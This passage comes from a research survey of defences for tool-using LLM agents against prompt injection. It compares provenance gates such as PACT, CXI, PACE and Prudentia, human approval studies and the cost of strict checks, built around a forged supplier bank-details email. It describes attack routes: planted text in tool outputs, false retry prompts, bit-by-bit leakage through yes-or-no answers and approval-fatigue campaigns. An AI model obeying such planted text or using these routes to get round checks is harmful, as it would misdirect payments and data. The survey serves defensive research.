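Their system, PACT (Provenance-Aware Capability Contracts), gives each tool a contract that assigns every argument one of six roles. It ranks sources in this order:

trusted constants > user > tool output > external content

The role determines the lowest-ranked source that may fill the argument:

| Role | Example | Lowest acceptable source |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Email recipient, bank account, file path | User |
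| Command | Shell command, database change | User or trusted constant, depending on the tool |
| Credential | Password, access token | Trusted constant |
| Content | Email body, report text | External content |
| Selector | Identifier of the object to act on | Depends on the tool |
| Control | A setting that lets the tool overwrite files | Strict default |

The same argument name can need different roles in different tools. An argument called "query" is content in a web search but a command if it changes a database.

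Every value carries a rank and a list of the sources that contributed to it. A value made by combining two others keeps both lists and takes the lower rank, as in taint tracking. Just before a call runs, PACT compares each argument's rank with the minimum for its role. It also checks that the contract forbids none of the argument's sources for that argument.

The list matters when information passes through several tools. If an internal tool reformats text from a web page, the result may rank as tool output, but the result's list still includes the page. In a controlled test, PACT stopped every attack when it used these lists and 80% of attacks when it didn't.

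### What PACT achieved in tests

Fan and colleagues first tested the rule on 17 scenarios, nine legitimate and eight malicious, with correct roles and sources supplied. PACT decided all 17 correctly. A version of CaMeL written for the test blocked all eight attacks but allowed only three of the nine legitimate calls. Their version of FIDES allowed six legitimate calls and blocked three attacks. Every scenario mixes trusted and untrusted arguments, so the test shows the value of checking arguments separately but is weak evidence of how the full CaMeL and FIDES systems would perform.

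The harder test used AgentDojo, with 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Software now had to infer the roles and sources, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for ambiguous ones. The table gives task completion rates without an attack, and the share of attacks that failed with no defence at all:

| Model | No defence | PACT | CaMeL | Attacks that failed with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
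| Qwen-turbo | 20.6% | 18.6% | 11.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen-plus | 60.8% | 45.4% | 29.9% | 88.9% |
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 38.1% | 29.9% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 42.3% | 28.9% | 96.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 46.4% | 30.9% | 88.9% |

PACT's task completion rate was 7 to 16 percentage points higher than CaMeL's. In the paper's results table, both stopped every attack on all five models, although the text reports 96.3% for PACT on Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus. Either way, the security evidence is weak because the undefended agents already resisted most of the attacks, which left PACT at most about three of the 27 attacker goals to stop.

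The paper's text supports the claim that most of the remaining errors come from inferring roles and sources. This is narrower than the claim in its full title, that checking arguments "solves enforcement" and leaves the model's reasoning as the bottleneck. On 20 real tools, the automatic process identified roles correctly 87.1% of the time and sources 77.4% of the time. The process relies partly on fixed rules, so these figures don't measure a model's reasoning alone.

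The undefended agents are better evidence for the title. They failed 39–79% of the tasks without a gate, and PACT raised the failure rate by at most 15 percentage points. But these are old models. A stronger one would fail fewer tasks on its own, and the gate's mistakes could then account for a larger share of the failures.

Systematic errors in the roles weaken PACT far more than random ones. When Fan and colleagues randomly mislabelled half of the roles, PACT still stopped 88% of attacks, helped by some general safety rules. When they labelled every target as content, it stopped 40%. A company that labelled account numbers as content would lose this protection on every payment.

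PACT blocked all 13 attacks and none of the 267 legitimate calls during a week of use outside the test suite. But it does not address harmful text in a content argument, or attacks that get the agent to call a dangerous tool with trusted arguments.

### When a trusted source supplies the wrong value

A value can come from a trusted source and still not be the one the user meant. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send a summary to their manager. The agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory, so the summary goes to the wrong people even though there was no attack.

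In 50 cases of this kind, a gate that checked only sources allowed every wrong call. Ameur and colleagues' system, IntentFlow, also compares each value with what the request authorises. It blocked all 50 wrong calls and allowed 50 comparable legitimate ones. But the researchers supplied the correct interpretation of each request, so the test did not measure how often a model would misread one.

The supplier register poses the same problem because it lists many accounts, all of them trusted. If the agent sends Harlow Print's £1,840 to another registered supplier, a check on the source alone will pass the payment. The rule has to require the account that the register lists for the intended payee.

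Comparing values with the request can be too strict when the request doesn't give the details. *CapLite* (2026) describes a gate that requires the important arguments of a call to exactly match values in the request. The employee's request, "Pay the supplier invoices that arrived this week", contains no supplier, amount or account, so this gate would refuse every payment.

In *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the acceptable source for each sensitive argument depends on the task. A model reads the request and other trusted information, but no outside content, and decides whether the argument must come from the request, may come from an authenticated sender the user named, or may come from the user's own records. Fixed software then checks each value against the chosen source.

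On the AgentDyn test suite, an agent using GPT-4o-mini completed 36.7% of tasks under these task-specific rules, 25.0% when the same default rules applied to every task, and 18.3% when every value had to appear in the request. Without a defence, it completed 46.7% of tasks, but 49.6% of attacks succeeded, compared with 0.3% under the task-specific rules. Choosing sources for each task therefore recovered much of the work lost under the other two sets of rules, with little loss of security.

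ROPE checks only that a value appears in an accepted source, so an attacker might still steer the agent towards the wrong entry in an accepted register. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) describes a gate that separately checks whether the evidence supports the value and whether its source has authority for the current task, and the Harlow Print payment needs both checks.

### How Context-to-Execution Integrity admits an action

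Correct arguments are still not enough if untrusted text can decide what a patch does or make the agent run a command twice. Santos-Grueiro designed Context-to-Execution Integrity (CXI) to close these routes for authority laundering. When a model proposes an action, the gate works as follows:

1. It puts the action into a standard form and records it in a manifest, together with the current state of the system, the account the agent is using and the version of the policy.
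2. It checks each protected field, meaning any field that selects, authorises or directs the action. Everything that influenced the field must have permission to do so, and at least one source must authorise the exact value.
3. If the action includes something that a computer will interpret, such as a patch or a command, the gate checks that someone or something with authority has approved its exact effect.
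4. It looks for a permit for this particular event and marks the permit as spent.
5. It runs the tool. If anything in the manifest has changed since the checks, the gate refuses.

Untrusted text can fill a protected field only through a typed release, which fixed code issues for one value and one field after checking the value. For example, a file path from a build log stays untrusted until the code has put it in standard form and confirmed that the file is in the permitted part of the project. Releases suit narrow kinds of value, such as a path, a time interval or an option from a short list. To fill an approval field, the code needs a reference to a real entry in the approval system.

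The agent may also quote the log in a comment without a release, because the quotation only conveys information. The developer must first show that the program receiving the comment treats it as inert text. The quotation keeps its untrusted label, so if another agent reads it later, that agent's gate treats it like any other outside text.

For a patch, CXI authorises the change it would make rather than its wording, because the wording legitimately depends on untrusted material, such as the bug report it responds to. A rule that required trusted wording would forbid almost every useful repair. The authorisation covers the version of the project the patch applies to, the files it alters and their contents before and after. Applying the same patch to another version has a different effect, so it needs new authorisation. For a database command, the authorisation covers the parsed command, the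 role under which it runs and the data it may change.

The permit for the event stops untrusted text from deciding when or how often an action happens. A log entry that reads "temporary failure, please retry" may be false, and checking the arguments of the second call would not catch this, because they would be as valid as they were the first time. The permit therefore specifies the operation, the number of retries, the operation's place in the sequence of actions and an expiry time. In ten simulated faults with 29 attempts to use permits, the gate rejected 19 attempts and recognised two as repeats, and no action took effect twice. An outside service could still perform an action twice if it does not recognise repeated requests.

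Santos-Grueiro compared CXI with an approximation of an argument-role check in a small sandbox test. The role check let through two of six unsafe actions. One was unsafe because of a patch's contents, and the other was an unauthorised retry. CXI stopped all six and allowed all six safe actions. The test uses cases chosen to bring out differences between the mechanisms, so it shows that the gaps exist but not how common they are.

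### The code-agent test

The main test of exact effects gave coding agents 400 tasks in software repositories:

| Outcome | Episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent completed the task safely | 231 |
| The gate could not parse the agent's output | 73 |
| The output was readable, but its effect had no authorisation | 61 |
| The gate authorised the action, but the task was not done | 35 |

Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised field, effect or event in any episode. The agents acted in 266 episodes, so the gate did not achieve this by refusing everything. Nor did the result depend on models proposing only authorised actions. In a separate test, four models wrote 240 actions, of which 45 contained an unauthorised field and 16 an unauthorised event, and the gate let none of them take effect.

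Whether an action counts as authorised depends on the rules that the gate enforces. If a rule wrongly classes a dangerous field as harmless, the action counts as authorised. Santos-Grueiro audited the rules for 24 kinds of action and found 18 problems, nine of them serious. Some rules had missed payloads that could change a computer's behaviour, and others had accepted ordinary language as approval. The final audit found no remaining problems that blocked use of those policies, but another developer's rules would need the same scrutiny.

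The gate also has to cover every route to an effect, including installation scripts, and the code that validates effects has to be sound. CXI ensures that the exact patch this code approves is the one that runs, even if the code has mistakenly approved a patch that subtly weakens a password check.

The test does not show how much legitimate work the gate prevents. Santos-Grueiro gives no completion rate for the same agents without the gate, so the 61 actions without authorisation could include useful work as well as dangerous proposals. A better model might produce fewer unreadable outputs than the 73 recorded here, and the 35 failed tasks are ordinary mistakes that a check on authority is not meant to catch.

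### How PACE combines permissions with information flow

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also checks a call's concrete effects, but derives the permissions from the user's authenticated request. Each permission is limited by purpose, resources, arguments, budget, expiry date and how far the agent may delegate it. Model-generated text cannot create or widen a permission.

PACE adds a check on how information has moved during the run. It draws a graph of the known flows and looks for a minimum cut, a set of links whose removal would keep untrusted or protected data from reaching a harmful effect. The cut could remove one argument and let the rest of the call proceed, but in practice PACE fell back on blocking the call. On AgentDyn tasks, it proposed a cut in 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls and never carried out a milder rewrite.

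Li and colleagues measured what each check contributed. These are their results for a subset of AgentDojo with the model Qwen-3.8-27B:

| Checks in use | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% |
| Information flow only | 0% | 13.6% |
| Effects only | 0% | 64.6% |
| Full system | 0% | 67.2% |

The information-flow check alone blocks too many calls, much as a label on the whole context does. The full system avoids this by restoring a blocked call if its effects fall within the user's permissions. Restoring these calls makes the system usable, but also means the paper's proof about cutting harmful paths does not cover the system Li and colleagues tested. The proof applies to a stricter version, for which they report no results.

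Attackers who adapted their text to the tested version still succeeded in none of 30 cases, compared with 21 without a defence. The defence's effect on task completion is less certain. Li and colleagues report a loss of at most three points on the full test suites, but in the AgentDyn part of the subset, completion fell from 66.7% to 33.3%.

### The Harlow Print payment, field by field

The employee's request leaves every detail of the payment to other sources. The company could assign them like this:

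| Part of the payment | What may settle it | What the email may contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | The supplier register | The name to look up |
| Account number | The register's entry for that payee | A reason to ask the employee |
| Amount | The invoice, up to the value of the purchase order | The figure of £1,840 |
| Date | The payment terms in the company's records | A due date within those terms |
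| Whether to pay | The employee's request and the record of past payments | An invoice that the request covers |

The email can only affect which registered payee is selected. If it names the wrong one, money could still go to a firm that is owed nothing, so the gate should also check that the purchase order belongs to the payee. The account number then comes from the payee's entry in the register, so payments will go to a new account once the employee has updated that entry.

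The amount is the hardest part, because it normally comes from an email that anyone could have sent. Something like a typed release would work. Fixed code could confirm that the figure is a single sum in pounds and no higher than the unpaid part of the purchase order, then release it only to the amount field. If the company does not use purchase orders, it can set a spending limit, as PACE does. This caps the loss from a false invoice but does not show that the invoice is false.

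The agent needs a rule for the payment date because a forger can exploit urgency. The email may ask for payment today to avoid a surcharge, but if the company's records list 30-day payment terms for Harlow Print, the agent should follow those terms.

The gate also needs to check the authority for the event itself, which here means whether to pay at all. The request could create one permit for each invoice, and the gate would mark it as used once the payment is sent. If a reminder then wrongly listed the invoice as unpaid, there would be no permit for a second payment. But if the permit depends only on the invoice number, a reminder with a slightly different number looks like a new bill. The number is harmless as text in the payment reference, but here it helps determine whether a payment is made. Checking what remains unpaid on the purchase order would catch the duplicate.

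Under these rules, the agent can pay the other eleven suppliers. A payment to Harlow Print's old account would also pass every check, even though the firm may have closed that account. The company therefore also needs a rule that an unresolved notice of new bank details suspends the permit for that supplier until the employee answers. The notice can then delay Harlow Print's payment without changing which account receives it.

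ROPE would block payment of the first invoice from a new printing firm, even a genuine one, until someone at the company added the firm to the register. In one of Ma and colleagues' tests, a user asked the agent to pay a genuine electricity bill, and the account number appeared only in the bill. ROPE blocked the payment because a forged number would also have come from the bill.

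## Ways for untrusted information to gain authority

Many tasks require an agent to act on something an outsider wrote. For example, an agent is of limited use to an accounts department if it cannot pay a genuine electricity bill because the account number appears only in the bill. A workable system therefore needs exceptions, and it has to control who can make them and how much each one allows.

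### Endorsement and declassification

Endorsement is a deliberate decision to treat a piece of untrusted information as trusted for a stated use. Its counterpart for secrets is declassification, a deliberate decision to let someone read information that its label would otherwise keep from them. Suppose the employee wants the agent to write to Harlow Print, "We have an account ending in 4417 on file. Has it changed?" Only the employee and the finance director may read the supplier register, so the employee has to declassify those four digits. If a forger controls Harlow Print's mailbox, they will see the digits too.

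Neither decision implies the other. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, endorsing a password leaves it as secret as before. Endorsement also has no effect if untrusted data determined whether the program reached that step, so a stranger's email cannot gain authority by making the program take a branch that endorses it.

Kolluri and colleagues apply a similar idea, called robust declassification, to secrets. The agent may send private data to someone who lacks permission to read it only if the decision to send it came from a trusted context, so an attacker cannot trigger the release. This still assumes that users who ask the agent to send a message know what is in it.

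*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a narrower exception, in which each release works once and covers only one agent, one destination, one exact message and particular versions of the message's sources. This precision is justified because nobody can take back a disclosure, whereas a company can withdraw an endorsement until the agent acts on it.

### Answers from a short list

A system can let untrusted text affect a plan while restricting what the text can contribute. In FIDES, the planner can query the quarantined model and require the answer to be yes or no, or a choice from a list. Software enforces this by ruling out any token that does not fit the required format as the model generates its answer.

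The answer's label records this restriction. Costa and colleagues rank types of answer by how much information they can carry:

yes or no ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text

An answer's label can include its type along with the usual information, so an answer might be labelled untrusted, public and yes-or-no. A policy can then allow a consequential action to be based on an untrusted yes or no, but not on untrusted free text.

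The request to create a calendar event if one of the user's three latest emails asks for a meeting would work as follows:

1. The planner calls the mailbox tool, and the software stores the emails in a variable.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model whether any of the emails requests a meeting, and allows only yes or no.
3. The planner looks at the answer. If it is no, the job is finished.
4. If it is yes, the planner asks the quarantined model to extract the date, time and participants in a fixed format. The software stores them in a second variable.
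5. The planner creates the event from that variable without seeing the details.

An outsider can determine whether the event appears and what it contains, because the details in step 5 come from the email, but cannot make the planner delete a file or send a message instead. If the calendar sends invitations automatically, it could invite a stranger named in a false participant list. A policy for the event's arguments would have to prevent that.

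The same method works with a list of tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding an email. Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks did not need them, so those results don't measure how well the method works.

*Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) tested Jev, a model that picks from a list of options instead of generating text. In each of 510 decisions, a tool's output contained text planted by an attacker, and the options included the action the attacker wanted. Jev chose that action in 1.8% of cases. The rate rose to 3.5% when the attacker could see Jev's probabilities and try 24 rewrites of the planted text.

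The attacks succeeded mostly when the decision was already close or the attacker had written most of the text. Outside those cases, the attacker succeeded once in 468. Jev is a different kind of model from the one in FIDES, so these rates may not apply there. But the results suggest that an emailed invoice is a riskier case, because its sender writes all of it.

### How much harm a short answer can do

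A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, but a series of choices can carry much more. Ten yes-or-no answers allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different outcomes, and twenty-seven allow over 134 million, enough to identify any eight-digit account number. A planner could rebuild the whole emailed number by asking whether each of its binary digits was a 1, even if each answer looked harmless.

The labels in FIDES would not reveal this, because joining two yes-or-no labels produces another yes-or-no label, which does not record how many answers a value depends on. An attacker cannot choose the planner's questions directly, so this would usually require a careless planner. A developer could still guard against it by limiting the number of answers from any one source.

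Counting bits does not measure the stakes, however. If the question is "Should this invoice be paid?", a forger needs to control only the one-bit answer. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* makes a related criticism of CaMeL, crediting it with fully protecting the choice of tools and the flow of data but not with any protection against text that biases the model's judgement.

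For the Harlow Print job, the danger depends on what each answer can set in motion:

| Question to the quarantined model | Worst result if the forger controls the answer |
|---|---|
| Which cost category does this invoice belong to? | A wrong entry in the accounts |
| Does this email announce new bank details? | An unnecessary question to the employee, or a payment to an old account |
| Should this invoice be paid? | A payment that the company does not owe |
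| Is the new account number genuine? | £1,840 sent to the forger |

All four answers could have the same label. A developer should therefore require the evidence that the most harmful action an answer can select would need on its own. Restricted answers work well for choosing among actions that are all acceptable, such as paying a registered account or asking the employee, but poorly for deciding whether something is true.

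### Confirmation from a trusted source

Information can also gain authority if a source with authority confirms it. In the simplest case, the company already holds the value. If Harlow Print's invoice repeats the account number in the register, software can compare the two and pay using the register's copy, so the emailed number never needs authority. Santos-Grueiro's typed releases also rely on a comparison with a trusted snapshot of the system.

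The new account number fails such a comparison, so the employee has to phone Harlow Print on the number in the register. Asking the firm to read out its account number is better than reading out the emailed one for confirmation, because a busy clerk might just agree. The call gives authority only to the fact that this account belongs to this supplier. The rest of the email, including any request to pay early, stays untrusted.

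Updating the register and then using it for the payment also avoids a problem with the strict rule in *The LLMbda Calculus*. The employee phoned only because of the email, so an endorsement inside the same run might have no effect. A later run that starts from the employee's request and uses the updated register does not depend on the email in that way.

A confirmation should cover only the exact value confirmed. If a second email then "corrects" a digit, the employee has to phone again. *L3M* (2026), which describes software for running agents, applies this principle to build files, the scripts that turn source code into a program. Only a person can approve a build file, and the system stores a hash of the approved file, a short fingerprint of its exact contents. If an agent then changes even a single character, the system refuses to run the file until a person approves it again.

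Confirmation works well for account numbers because they can usually be checked against an independent record or through a separate channel. The company might compare the account on the electricity bill with last year's payments. But nobody keeps a trusted record of what an emailed to-do list should contain, so the authority to act on it may have to come from the user.

### Ten approvals or one endorsement

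Endorsing the emailed to-do list once can replace ten separate approvals. Prudentia, which Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, tries to choose whichever option interrupts the user less.

It differs from FIDES mainly in the information its planner has. Each tool's description includes the policy that applies to it, and the planner tracks the label of its own context. Before opening a variable that contains untrusted text, the planner must explain why it needs to and list the calls it intends to make afterwards. It then either asks the user to endorse the text or opens it without asking, which makes its context untrusted.

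It is sometimes best not to ask the user to endorse untrusted text. In one test run, the user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a password reset link. Both tasks required reading untrusted text, but neither required a consequential action afterwards, so Prudentia opened the text without endorsement and answered without interrupting the user.

Kolluri and colleagues measure TCR@k, the share of tasks completed with at most k interventions each. They also measure intervention load, the total number of interventions across all completed tasks.

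The to-do list adds ten to the load and counts only from TCR@10 upwards with separate approvals, but adds one and counts from TCR@1 with endorsement. One weakness of the load is that it leaves out failed tasks. With GPT-4o, FIDES had a load of 7.8 and completed 56.3% of tasks, while an agent that asked about every consequential call had a load of 59.4 and completed 72.2%. The measures also treat every intervention as equal work, although reading a long email takes longer than approving one calendar entry.

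### Prudentia's results

These are the results on AgentDojo for an older model and a newer one. The load is the average total for one run through the tasks:

| Agent | o3-mini, no human help | GPT-5, no human help | GPT-5, unlimited help | GPT-5, intervention load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every consequential call | 24.3% | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic labels | 35.5% | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
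| FIDES | 50.1% | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

The o3-mini figures illustrate the complaint by Kolluri and colleagues about earlier comparisons. FIDES completed 50.1% of tasks, 12.4 points below the 62.5% completed by an agent without labels that had unlimited approvals. When neither agent may ask for help, FIDES is 25.8 points ahead.

This argument is right for a company that would otherwise require approval for every consequential call. If the company would have required no approvals, the older comparison applies, because the labels then stop work that would have gone ahead.

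Without human help, Prudentia led FIDES by 9.0 points with o3-mini and 15.6 with GPT-5, but trailed it by 7.8 with GPT-4o. Planning around labels apparently requires a capable model, and since GPT-5 dates from August 2025, current models may well do better.

On WASP, no attack diverted Prudentia, while attacks diverted the undefended agent in 14.6–61.1% of cases, depending on the site and the model. Prudentia needed no approvals. Its completion rate was higher than the undefended agent's in seven of the eight combinations of site and model, and equal in the other. With o3-mini on Reddit, for instance, Prudentia completed 58.3% of tasks and the undefended agent 25.0%, because planted text often confused the undefended agent. These tasks never require the agent to read the untrusted text, so they do not test endorsement.

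All these results assume that people judge requests correctly and stop every call that an attack caused. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that frequent requests can lead people to approve actions without thinking carefully.

### Do people catch bad requests?

The largest recent test suggests that people supervising an AI agent seldom refuse dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who supervised a coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

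The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, since it was replacing these requests with an automated check. But the result is consistent with figures from real use of Claude Code, where users approved 97% of individual permission requests and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. Most requests are presumably safe, so a high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness.

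Fatigue explains only part of the problem. Even if a company cut the number of requests enough that its staff always performed as well as the testers did early on, the staff would still miss about 83% of dangerous commands. Prudentia therefore improves security by requiring people to intervene less often, but this does not justify assuming that they judge correctly when they do.

Lay users did better in an experiment with fewer decisions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action separately blocked 59.6% of those seven. They may have welcomed some of the ones they allowed, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% approved.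 But 35% let the agent read private messages it did not need.

Yan also tested whether people could settle such questions in advance by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions to the moment of action. When asked, they approved 66.8% of the excessive actions, compared with 40.3% among people who decided on each action separately. Overall, the group with rules blocked a smaller share of excessive actions, by about 20 percentage points. Some people in that group were recruited in a later round that assigned everyone to it, so assignment was not fully random.

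The result shows why permanent endorsements are risky. An employee who told the agent to always trust email from Harlow Print would have no chance to notice a forged message. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) makes the same criticism of "always allow" buttons, which reduce approval fatigue by quietly widening what the agent trusts.

People also disagree about what counts as dangerous. When reviewers labelled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some apparent mistakes may therefore be differences of opinion, although this is unlikely to explain a payment to a thief.

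An attacker can exploit tired reviewers. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to cause approval fatigue or to present harmless-looking summaries. A forger could send the company a dozen trivial corrections to addresses and phone numbers before sending the change of bank details.

### What the approval request should show

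Better information helps reviewers considerably. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of approval request on 80 volunteers. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Planted text causes the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file and then ask for approval to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so nothing in the final request looks wrong.

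| What the request shows | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice scenario, the last version states that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that the agent is about to send it to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from adding facts, and the further gain from arranging them could be due to chance. Half of the requests were unsafe, which may have made the volunteers more alert than an employee who sees one forgery a year. Even so, they approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests in the best case.

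The facts in the request must also come from somewhere the attacker cannot alter. In Prudentia, labels decide when the agent must ask, so planted text cannot suppress the question, but Kolluri and colleagues left the design of the request to future work. If the model writes the description, an attacker may be able to influence what it says. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser that builds the request from the form it is about to submit. The browser reads the recipient and the amount directly from the form, displays them outside the web page and checks them again just before submission.

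In tests on 24 scenarios, attacks succeeded 68–100% of the time without this card, depending on the model, and never with it. The agent completed 78% of legitimate tasks. Software simulated the user, so the result shows that the card is accurate but does not show whether people read it.

A company can test whether its own reviewers check what they approve. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers refuse, and planting wrong proposals that the system blocks before they take effect. If reviewers approve the planted proposals, the agent is in practice running without supervision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that the reviewer should not be someone who benefits from approving. For example, an employee whose printing job is waiting for Harlow Print's next delivery is a poor choice to review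 a payment to Harlow Print.

### Using people for fewer and better questions

Automated review can take over some decisions. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline as sessions got longer. That is far better than the testers did, but those commands were plainly dangerous. A payment to a new account looks ordinary, and a model that reads the forged notice can't check it any better than the agent can. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

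For the Harlow Print payment, the company can stop relying on an employee's click by making the payment tool accept only accounts in the register, so that nobody can approve the emailed number directly. An employee in a hurry could still copy the number from the email into the register, so a second person might have to confirm that the employee phoned the supplier.

The to-do list needs a different remedy. The software could extract the ten items and show the user a single plan of the exact actions, with their recipients and amounts. Approval would then cover only those actions, and the user could strike out any item a stranger had added.

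Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed and 3% of individual permission requests, which is some evidence that people examine plans more closely than single requests. But a plan gives users more to disagree with, and many may have rejected plans because they wanted the work done differently, not because they had spotted a danger.

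## What strict checks cost in legitimate work

A gate that blocked every payment would never let through £1,840 to a forger, but it would be useless. All the designs described so far block some work the user wanted, pass it to a person, or keep the agent from reading something it needed. Researchers measure these drawbacks in several ways, and a system can do well on one measure and badly on another.

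### Recall, completion, missing information and delay

The recall of a gate is the share of legitimate actions that it lets through:

recall = legitimate actions allowed ÷ legitimate actions proposed

Harmful proposals do not count, so AMV-Guard had perfect recall in its main test even though it stopped most proposals.

An agent can fail many tasks even when the gate has high recall, because one blocked step can ruin a whole task. Suppose a job needs ten payments and the gate allows each legitimate payment with probability 0.95. If the errors are independent, the agent finishes only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of such jobs.

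Recall also depends on what the agent proposes. Costa and colleagues tested an agent that kept all untrusted text in variables it could never open. It completed 47.5% of office tasks without the gate and 48.0% with it, because it proposed few actions that the gate would refuse. It failed more than half the tasks either way, largely because it could not read what it needed.

The completion rate can include tasks in which the agent lacked relevant information. The same agent recommended the right hotel without seeing any ratings, and identified a New Year's gift because only one payment was dated 1 January. AgentDojo counted both guesses as successes. It also counted doing nothing as a success when a task lacked the details needed to pay a bill.

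Strict checks also cause delays, which the completion rate doesn't measure. A payment that waits three days for approval counts the same as one that goes out at once. The computing time is minor by comparison. In tests by Kolluri and colleagues with GPT-4o, an average bank task took 2.9 turns with basic labels, 4.5 with FIDES and 6.2 with Prudentia, while the cost rose from 0.4 to 3.9 US cents. An employee's time costs far more than that, so delays are expensive when somebody has to answer a question.

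### An invented example with 10,000 calls

Attacks are rare compared with ordinary work, so even a small error rate on legitimate calls produces many mistaken refusals. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 consequential calls a month, of which attacks cause 10. Two gates both stop all 10 attacks but differ in recall, and an employee spends £5 of working time on each blocked call:

| | 95% recall | 99.5% recall |
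|---|---|---|
| Legitimate calls blocked | About 500 | About 50 |
| Attacks as a share of blocked calls | 2% | 17% |
| Monthly cost of reviews | £2,550 | £300 |
| Cost per attack stopped | £255 | £30 |

The gate with 95% recall is worth having if an average attack would cost more than £255. It easily pays for itself if the attacks resemble the Harlow Print forgery. If the agents only post comments on web pages, and a bad comment costs £10 to fix, neither gate is worth its cost.

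The answer changes if nobody reviews the blocked calls and the company loses the work. If each lost call costs £50, the first gate costs about £2,500 per attack stopped, which is more than the £1,840 at stake. The second gate costs about £250 per attack stopped, so it is still worth using.

A strict gate is harder to justify for a model that resists attacks well, unless a single successful attack would be very harmful. If training reduces the number of calls caused by attacks from 10 to 1, the gate still blocks about 500 legitimate calls, so the number of legitimate calls blocked per attack stopped rises about tenfold.

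Accepting a less secure gate can even make sense. Suppose the gate with 99.5% recall missed one of the ten attacks. It would still save about £2,255 a month in reviews compared with the other gate, which is more than a £1,840 theft would cost. But this holds only if the attacker does not learn what got through and repeat it, and if the missed attack could not leak the company's customer records.

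These figures hold only if the reviewer recognises the attacks. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and at that rate only one or two of the ten attacks would stay blocked. A reviewer who sees one attack among 51 blocked calls has little reason to expect the next blocked call to be dangerous.

### What the FIDES tests found

The most detailed measurements of this trade-off come from Costa and colleagues' 2025 tests with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. No attacks succeeded against the agent with checks, while 152 succeeded against the basic agent without them. Another 20 succeeded against a different defence, which had the model choose its tools before it read anything.

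The completion rates, measured without attacks, show what the checks cost:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The checks cut the basic agent's completion rate by more than half in banking and by more than three quarters in Slack. Travel was the exception, because many travel tasks use tools that the policy allows after the agent has read untrusted text, as long as no private data leaks. FIDES did worse than the basic agent in travel because GPT-4o often handled the variables badly.

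These results don't cover the Harlow Print forgery. For payments, the gate in these tests checked whether the decision to pay came from a trusted context, but not the labels on the arguments. FIDES could therefore have sent money to an account number from an email, provided the planner had not opened the email. A rule that also required a trusted account number would have prevented this, but it would probably have blocked more legitimate payments.

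### Losses due to the rule and losses due to the model

Some tasks fail because the rule forbids a step they need, and others because the model plans badly. Costa and colleagues expected an ideal model to complete every data-independent task under their rules, so the share of data-dependent tasks gives a rough ceiling for FIDES:

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-dependent tasks | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |
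| Approximate ceiling | 95.0% | 90.0% | 56.2% | 57.1% |
| FIDES with checks, GPT-4o | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| FIDES with checks, o1 | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |
| Basic agent without checks, o1 | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% |

In banking, FIDES with the stronger model, o1, reached the ceiling, so an even better planner could gain little there under the same rule. The basic o1 agent without checks completed 96.2% of the tasks, 40 points more than FIDES, because of the rule. When the basic agent ran with checks, it completed 37.5% of banking tasks with either o1 or GPT-4o.

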